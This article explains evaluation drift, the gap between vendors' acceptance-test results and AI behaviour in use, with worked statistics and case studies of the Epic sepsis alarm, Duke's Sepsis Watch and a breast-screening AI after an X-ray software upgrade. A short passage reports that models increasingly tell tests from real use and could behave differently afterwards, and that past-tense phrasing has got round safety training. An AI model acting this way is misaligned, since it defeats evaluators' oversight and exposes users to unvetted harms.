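# Evaluation drift after AI deployment: why a vendor's acceptance tests fail to predict behaviour in use

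## What an acceptance test shows and how its result can go out of date

Hospitals, police forces and employers often use AI systems built by another organisation. The vendor (the organisation that builds or supplies the system) provides a report showing that the system passed its tests, for example by finding most of the tumours or matching most of the faces. The operator (the institution that runs the system in its own work) then starts using it. Some months later, a manager asks how well the system works on the operator's own cases. Nobody can answer, because the only figure available is the vendor's, which was measured earlier, at another place and on different cases.

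An acceptance test is one whose result someone uses to decide whether a system is fit to buy or put into service. Evaluation drift is the gap between what that test measured and what the system now does in use. The gap changes over time, but a good part of it can be present from the first day of use. Even an honest and careful test can leave a gap, because it measures one version of a system on one set of cases, and the operating environment (the people, data, equipment, settings and working practices around the system in use) may be quite different from the test conditions.

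### Tests at the supplier's premises and at the customer's site

Engineers who buy machinery dealt with this problem long before anyone sold AI, by splitting acceptance into two tests. A factory acceptance test takes place at the supplier's premises before delivery, and a site acceptance test takes place after delivery, where the machine will work. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), the current international standard for such tests of industrial control systems, has checklists for both and a way for the owner, buyer and vendor to agree beforehand who tests what.

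Under the European Union's rules for medicine factories, set out in the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), a manufacturer need not repeat some factory tests on site if it can show that transport and installation do not affect how the equipment functions. This is sensible for a tablet press, where the likely problems between factory and plant are damage in transit and faulty installation. Given the same images and settings, a copied image classifier should produce the same outputs at the hospital as it did at the vendor's office. A buyer who took the clause literally might therefore decide that nothing needs testing again, even though the hospital's images differ from the vendor's.

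A later stage in *Annex 15*, "performance qualification", comes closer to what an AI buyer needs. The manufacturer runs the equipment with real production materials, or with substitutes proven equivalent, across the range of conditions it expects. The AI counterpart is local validation, which means testing the system on the operator's own cases, equipment and settings. The European Commission also tells manufacturers to re-evaluate equipment at an appropriate frequency and to consider "the possibility of small changes over time", so even for steel machinery a pass is valid only for a limited time.

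The US military distinguishes developmental from operational tests by who runs them and how realistic they are. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes developmental testing as done by contractors and the government to get feedback on a design. The government alone does operational testing, to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. In the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of equipment that "typical military users" will have to use. Another section keeps a major weapons programme in low-rate production until the first operational test is complete. The contractor's employees may not help conduct that test, except for those who will support the weapon in combat, and an assessment based only on computer modelling,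 simulation or programme documents does not count. By this standard, a hospital or council that has only the vendor's report has a developmental test result but no operational one.

### The day-one gap and later drift

Some notation helps separate the initial gap between test error and live error from the gap that grows later. Each case has an error of 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. R_test is the average error over the test cases. R_t is the average error over the cases that arrive in live use at time t, with the system configured as it is at that time. R_0 is the live error when the operator first switches the system on.

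Reliability engineers call the pattern of inputs that a system receives in use its operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) defines the live error rate as the probability that the classifier gets an input drawn from this profile wrong. Using ordinary accuracy testing to estimate this rate assumes that the test set has the same profile.

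The difference between live error and test error splits into two parts:

R_t − R_test = (R_0 − R_test) + (R_t − R_0)

R_0 is added once and subtracted once, so the identity holds for any values. The first bracket is the day-one gap, the part of evaluation drift already present at switch-on. The second is later drift, the part that builds up afterwards. Suppose a system errs on 6% of test cases, on 10% of live cases in its first week and on 13% a year later. The total gap is seven percentage points, of which four were there from the start. An operator who first measures live errors after a year sees only the 13%, and may well attribute the whole gap to changes during that year. The two parts can also have opposite signs, in which case they offset each other in the total.

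*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a review that uses ophthalmology as its example, draws much the same distinction between "setting drift", where a model is used in a different place from where its data came from, and "temporal drift", where conditions change over time.

Separating the day-one gap from later drift is useful because different measurements reveal them. Local validation can expose a day-one gap before anyone relies on the system. So can a silent trial, in which the operator runs the system on live cases and records its output without acting on it. Detecting later drift requires post-deployment monitoring, which is repeated measurement of a system, its inputs or its effects while it is in use, sometimes with statistical alarms that compare recent inputs with older ones. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges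 to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, call for such monitoring because most testing before release happens in controlled settings that leave out real-world dynamics.

Test results can differ from behaviour in use on day one simply because of the proportions of the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example. A vendor guarantees that a system will tell cats from dogs correctly in 90% of cases in Germany. The system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each pick 1,000 pictures and label them all correctly. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. The other takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%, so the system fails. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, which gives a true accuracy of 90.7%. The first tester therefore understates the error rate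 by 3.3 percentage points, and the second overstates it by 4.7.

As Wiesbrock points out, both could have arrived at 90.7% by weighting their results to the real ratio. This works only if somebody knows the real ratio and the cats in the test look like the cats in use. Scores also vary by chance. With 1,000 pictures and a score of 94%, the 95% margin of error is about one and a half points either way, so an operator who later measures 93% does not yet have evidence of drift.

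### What can change

A deployed system's error depends on which inputs arrive, what the right answer to each input is, and how the system and the people who use it work together. Any of these can differ from the test on the first day of use or change later. In a hypothetical example, a council buys a camera system for a car park. The system photographs each windscreen, scores how likely the car is to have no valid permit, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The vendor tested it on photographs taken in another town in summer.

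In winter, frost covers half the windscreens, so the inputs differ from those in the test. Statisticians call this change covariate shift. It can also happen in hospitals. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its screening procedure, after which staff may record fewer of the laboratory values that a model relies on most.

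The frequency of true cases can change as well. After the council has sent out fines for a few weeks, fewer drivers park without a permit. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, the most obvious difference between hospitals' data is how often disease occurs.

Then the council declares that last year's green permits no longer count. The photographs look the same, but the right answer for some of them has flipped. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between input and outcome. It often occurs together with changes in the inputs. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes a case from the coronavirus pandemic, when hospitals introduced new diagnosis codes. Both the frequency of the codes and the relations among them changed, and prediction models that had learned from the older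 codes got worse from 2020 onwards.

The equipment that supplies an AI's input can change while the AI itself stays the same. For example, a contractor might replace the car park's camera with one that sharpens every picture, without any change to the council's software. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, warn that failures can lie in data collection or in the connections between components, where testing the model alone will not reveal them.

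The threshold, which is the score that triggers an alert, is easier to change than a camera. After a run of complaints from drivers who did have permits, a manager raises it. The system then produces fewer wrongful alerts but misses more cars without permits, and the vendor's published figures no longer apply because they were measured at the old threshold.

A vendor update goes further and replaces the tested system itself. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence about a "test article", the particular item tested, supports claims about the fielded system only to the extent that the two and their conditions match. Some newer systems change even without a vendor update. For example, an AI agent that keeps a memory of earlier sessions is a different test article from one week to the next, and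 the vendor has no update to announce.

Finally, people adapt. At first the wardens walk over to every flagged car, but by spring they print the fine from the screen. Drivers discover that a folded sheet of the right colour fools the camera. The drivers' trick raises the software's error rate, while the wardens' habit doesn't change that rate but lets more wrong fines reach the public, because nobody catches the mistakes any more. An operator therefore has to decide whether R_t means the error of the software, which is usually all a vendor's test covers, or the error of the whole arrangement, including the wardens.

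The conditions in which a system is used can change slowly or suddenly. A new camera can change the images a system receives within an afternoon. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on health data, contrasts the slow rise in life expectancy with the sudden fall in deaths from an infectious disease after a vaccination campaign.

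### Why the same system can produce worse alerts

An average error combines two kinds of mistake, missing a true case and flagging a non-case. Four measures separate them. In the car park, a true case is a car without a valid permit.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct.
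- AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Sensitivity and specificity each look at one group of cars only, so neither depends directly on how large the other group is. PPV mixes the groups and depends on it heavily. With p for the share of true cases:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

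Suppose the camera system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the first month 20% of cars lack a permit. After the fines, 2% do. For every 1,000 cars:

| | 20% lack a permit | 2% lack a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without a permit | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Cars with a permit | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |
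| Overall error | 12% | 10.2% |

In the first month, two in three alerts are right. Later, only about one in seven is, although the software, camera and threshold are unchanged. The bottom row is troubling because overall error fell, so an operator who tracked only the average would record an improvement during the months in which wardens learned to distrust the alerts.

AUROC would not have revealed the problem either. It compares true cases with non-cases one pair at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common each is or on any threshold. Even if a vendor reports an excellent and accurate AUROC, a buyer cannot tell from it how many alerts will be false.

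The table simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity constant. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* observes that the underlying difference between places is how common each cause of a disease is, and that a model may detect some causes better than others. In the car park, the drivers who still park without a permit after the fines may be mostly those with good forgeries. Sensitivity would then fall too, and PPV would be below 14%.

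To calculate any of these figures in live use, the operator needs labels, which are the true outcomes to check the system's output against. These often become known only later. The figures the operator can calculate also depend on which cases it labels. A warden who inspects only flagged cars can work out PPV but not sensitivity, because nobody has looked at the cars the system let through.

### What a test without failures can prove

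If a vendor reports no failures in n test cases, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that limit is about 1%.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small clinical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten cases the exact limit is 26% and the approximation gives 30%, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves the 3/n approximation for samples above 30.

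The rule helps prevent over-reading a clean result. It would take some 30,000 clean cases to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. For harms that occur on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of a false pass below 5%. For very rare harms, no practical number of prompts is enough.

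All this assumes that the cases are independent (300 scans of 30 patients do not count as 300) and that the testers would notice a failure. It also assumes that the test cases are drawn in the way live cases arrive, which is where acceptance tests are most vulnerable. Suppose the car park vendor's 300 clean photographs all show daylight. The 1% limit is then valid only for daylight. If one car in five arrives after dark and the system misjudges a quarter of those, the live error rate is at least 5%, five times the supposed maximum. Another 3,000 clean daylight photographs would bring the calculated limit below 0.1% without changing the live rate. Including a few night photographs might not help much either. If there were three among the 300, the system would get all three right 42% of the time.

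Kaur lists this match between test inputs and live inputs as a requirement separate from sample size. The match can also lapse after deployment. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) notes that a system's operational profile may change once it is in use, and proposes continuing to count which kinds of input arrive and revising the risk estimate accordingly.

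A council can write down the conditions in its car park, but hardly anyone can say in advance what cases will come up when people use a general-purpose chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes a resulting "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". It gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, scores miss behaviour that appears in real conversations. In one cited study, language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed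 close to those of more reliable models. Third, no tester can foresee every use. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round a model's safety training.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The rule of three does not account for this. Even if a tester drew prompts from the same distribution as live ones, a model that recognised the test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

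## The Epic sepsis alarm in the vendor's tests and in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which they need to start early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that linked each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, and doctors often can't be certain a patient had it until afterwards.

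Epic Systems, an American company, sells the electronic record system that many hospitals use for notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model takes data such as age, laboratory results and medication from a patient's record, multiplies each item by a fixed weight and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays).

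Researchers had published many sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, vendors of electronic health records largely filled this gap by building alerts into the record, where clinicians could easily reach them. Hospitals also had reason to want an alarm, since guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on it. Hundreds of US hospitals switched Epic's model on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

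### The 2021 Michigan study

Epic's documentation gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the model at their own hospital, which had not supplied any of the development data. The study covered 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

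The alarm's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

To see how often an alert would have added to ordinary care, the researchers also counted the patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. There were 183, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

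Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also argued that the model is meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that in real time it would likely have found 183 who might otherwise have been missed.

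The objection about the threshold is weak. Six is within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63. The argument based on the 183 patients is stronger. A hospital might reasonably accept 38 checks to reach one person whose treatment is late, if it has enough nurses to do them.

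### How the test defined sepsis

No single laboratory result shows whether a patient has sepsis, so anyone testing a model has to choose a rule for who had it and when it began. For the first version of its model, Epic used billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they met public surveillance criteria, or if they had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

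Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Hospitals bill differently from one another, so billing codes don't identify sepsis reliably. Worse, a model built on Epic's rule learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise and when, but an alarm would help most in the cases they miss. Singh said Epic had measured something less useful to hospitals and patients, but he did not accuse it of a faulty analysis.

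Dutta and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the definition of sepsis matters this much. They cite an evaluation of the first version elsewhere that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. They tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, in a silent trial of 198,494 encounters, and applied three common definitions to the same patients and scores. The table gives PPV at a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity.

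| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could honestly report any of these AUROCs for the same software in the same hospitals. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because fewer patients meet its criteria. A buyer would need to know which definition the vendor used and whether it fits the hospital's purpose. For example, a hospital that wants to improve its federal quality scores would want the SEP-1 results.

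### Which patients the test included

A model's AUROC also depends on which patients without sepsis are included. In the trial at Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were easy to tell from someone with sepsis. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. A figure for the whole hospital would overstate the model's performance for these admitted patients, whose alerts a ward nurse would see.

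The population can differ in other ways too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston, where 59% of patients were Hispanic, 26% were Black and many were poor. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV 7.6%. The researchers think that differences from the population on which Epic built the model probably contributed to these low figures. That is plausible, but they also defined sepsis differently from Epic, and the two effects cannot be separated with their data.

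When the researchers counted sepsis at any time during the encounter, PPV rose to 31.4%, but this figure includes late alerts. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

### One score per patient or every score

The alarm scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a five-day stay produces about 480 scores. Most evaluators keep only one, usually the highest before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much this choice matters. They ran version 2 silently, without training it on local data, for 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

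Judged per patient, the alarm had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one. The researchers then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC averaged 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

Scoring per patient overstates the model's performance in two ways. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts researchers' per-patient analysis used only the eight hours before onset, so it did not count an alarm raised two days too early. Patients without sepsis also left much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them. Scoring per prediction also has a weakness, because the result depends on the time window the analyst picks.

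Using one score per hospitalisation cannot explain why Michigan's AUROC was below Epic's, since the Michigan researchers did the same. But because of this choice, even their poor figures may make the alerts look more accurate than a nurse would find them.

### Scores issued after treatment had begun

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, takes blood cultures and prescribes antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. Most tests would count a jump in the score at 1 p.m. as an early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the prescription could raise the score.

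*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. The study covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and used a score threshold of 6. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

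| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row is the one that matters for an early warning, and its AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Epic's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the top two rows, so a test that included even some of the late scores could produce a similar figure.

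The AUROC may also have fallen because a record contains less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. When they removed the scores issued after treatment began, this model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the lack of early data lowered both AUROCs by about the same amount, it accounts for 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and the rest came from the Epic model's reliance on what clinicians were already doing. The results by type of order fit this explanation. Epic's AUROC fell to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture order, which doctors tend to place when they strongly suspect sepsis, but only to 0.61 when they used the first order for fluids as the cut-off.

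### Differences between hospitals

Results vary widely even when researchers use the same method at every hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model's first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest this may be because very sick people without sepsis are hard to tell from those who have it.

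Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in both hospitals where fewer than 5% had it. A large cancer centre that bought the model because of its average performance would therefore probably have got worse results than that.

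The review covers 22 independent studies of seven Epic tools, with about 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported. The pooled figures were also lower than Epic's for the tools that predict death within a year (0.76 against 0.89) and unplanned readmission (0.70 against 0.73). But for Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care, the pooled figure was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. So a vendor's figure can be accurate at other sites, and the size of the gap depends on the tool.

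The pooled 0.65 is based on less evidence than one would expect from the number of patients. Only three of the 22 studies concern the sepsis model, and all three tested its first version. Two come from Michigan, and one of these covers a period entirely within the other's. Chance explains almost none of the variation in results between sites, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such tools silently first and then pay for continued monitoring.

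### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The gap described so far was present from the first day of use. Later drift became visible in spring 2020, when nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the sepsis model was raising too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses were right. They counted alerts at a threshold of 6 in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day, and compared the hospitals relative to the date of each one's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, and daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363.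 The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Alerts probably increased because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody can tell from these counts whether its error rate rose. But a ward's routine for responding to alerts may fail when the number of alerts grows by almost half. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections.

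Monitoring the share of patients with an alert could have caught this without any labels. That share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first case, then rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23% in the following weeks. A weekly plot would have shown an unusual value by the third week of the outbreak at the latest, perhaps a week before Michigan paused its alerts. The plot could not have shown whether the alerts were correct, but it would have given the hospital a reason to check.

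### Version 2 and training on local data

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, uses the clinical Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 encounters.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They followed 227,091 encounters after the systems switched it on, while version 1 ran silently. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

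| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the hospitals' results were close to or above that range.

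The problem with late scores also shrank. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no fall in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, so the alarm may still rely partly on clinicians' suspicions.

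The evidence doesn't show that local training produced these results, because all four systems had trained the model and there was no untrained copy to compare. At Tufts, the untrained version reached 0.86 per patient, in the middle of the trained sites' range. Epic had changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and those changes may explain much of the results.

Sites still differed widely after local training. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 catches the same share at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. Accuracy was again lower at the two health systems with the most sepsis.

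The last row of the table shows a further limit, which comes from Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there drops from 60% to about 42%.

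Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but cannot make the remaining ones more accurate. Muting may also do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

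An alarm with a low PPV may still help patients. One hospital's before-and-after study of version 1 found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, although Dutta and colleagues caution that the study relied on billing codes and that staff looking for sepsis also find milder cases. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a children's sepsis alarm performed worse than its vendor had reported, but that children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the hospitals introduced it. There was no statistically significant change in deaths.

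Dutta and colleagues also looked for later drift in version 2 and found none, but their trial lasted less than six months. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Why Duke's Sepsis Watch worked elsewhere

Duke University in North Carolina built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, from 2014 and 2015 patient records, and has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at Summa's four emergency departments, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 in earlier tests at Duke. The AUROC therefore did not fall when the model was used in another state, several years later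 and during a pandemic.

The conditions of the test help to explain this. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports that the researchers defined sepsis at Summa by the same rule as at Duke, so the definition could not cause a gap between the two sites' results. They tested only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Sepsis is easiest to predict in the emergency department, because mildly ill and gravely ill people arrive there together. Epic's version 2 also does best there. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

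Valan and colleagues partly credit the diversity of the patients in Duke's training data, 30% of whom were Black. The model performed about equally well for Black and White patients at Summa, but a single transfer cannot show that diversity was the reason. Most of the researchers work at Duke, so this was a developer's test, though on another organisation's patients.

At a sensitivity of 60%, Sepsis Watch's PPV was between 16% and 24% at the four sites, about the same as for version 2 of Epic's model. The researchers stopped counting scores once a patient met the sepsis criteria, but they kept scores from after a doctor had begun treatment. Treatment could have affected those scores because the model uses medication data. To find out why Sepsis Watch's performance held up between Duke and Ohio, someone would have to test it on Summa's wards as well, and test Epic's first version on the same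 emergency patients using Duke's definition of sepsis.

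## Breast-screening AI after a change to the X-ray machines

A breast-screening AI works from X-ray images, so its scores can change when a hospital alters the machine that takes them, even if the women screened and their cancers stay the same.

In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women between about 50 and 70 for a mammogram, which is a breast X-ray, every three years. Two readers examine each set of images. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In Grampian, a region of north-east Scotland, the service recalled 5.0% of the women it screened between 2016 and 2019 and found cancer in 0.8%. Screening also misses some cancers, called interval cancers, which come to light before the next appointment.

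A screening AI scores each mammogram for how suspicious it looks, and a score at or above the threshold counts as a vote for recall. A hospital can use this vote in place of the second reader's, or as an extra check on women whom both readers have cleared. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS programme because it considers the evidence insufficient.

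### A preset threshold in Grampian

Mia is a screening AI from Kheiron Medical Technologies, a British company that is now part of DeepHealth. It scores each mammogram between 0 and 1, with a threshold preset by the vendor at 0.1117. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia on images of 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Because the images were from past screenings, Mia's scores did not affect anyone's care. Academic data scientists did the analysis in a workspace the vendor could not access.

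At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women whose images the researchers had not set aside for choosing a new threshold. It would have flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in this group, but it would also have recalled 21,631 other women. A buyer who saw only Mia's AUROC, which was 0.95, would have had no warning of the high recall rate.

The vendor had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and had calibrated it on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia. Grampian used a newer model, the Selenia Dimensions, on which nobody had evaluated Mia before.

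Kheiron then calculated a local threshold of 0.2938 from a sample of Grampian's own mammograms. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold for each X-ray machine, they found sudden jumps. The rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the jump and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, about three times as high. Mia had not changed, but the researchers found from the image headers, the technical data stored with each picture, that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

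The upgrade had no apparent effect on the human readers, so anyone relying on radiologists to complain about the images would have had no warning. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, and the first reader's sensitivity barely changed.

Kheiron eventually set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. With these thresholds, which correct for the upgrade, Mia's recall rate was 13.0%. If Grampian had switched Mia on with the vendor's setting, there would have been a large gap between tested and actual performance on the first day, and each upgrade would have added further drift.

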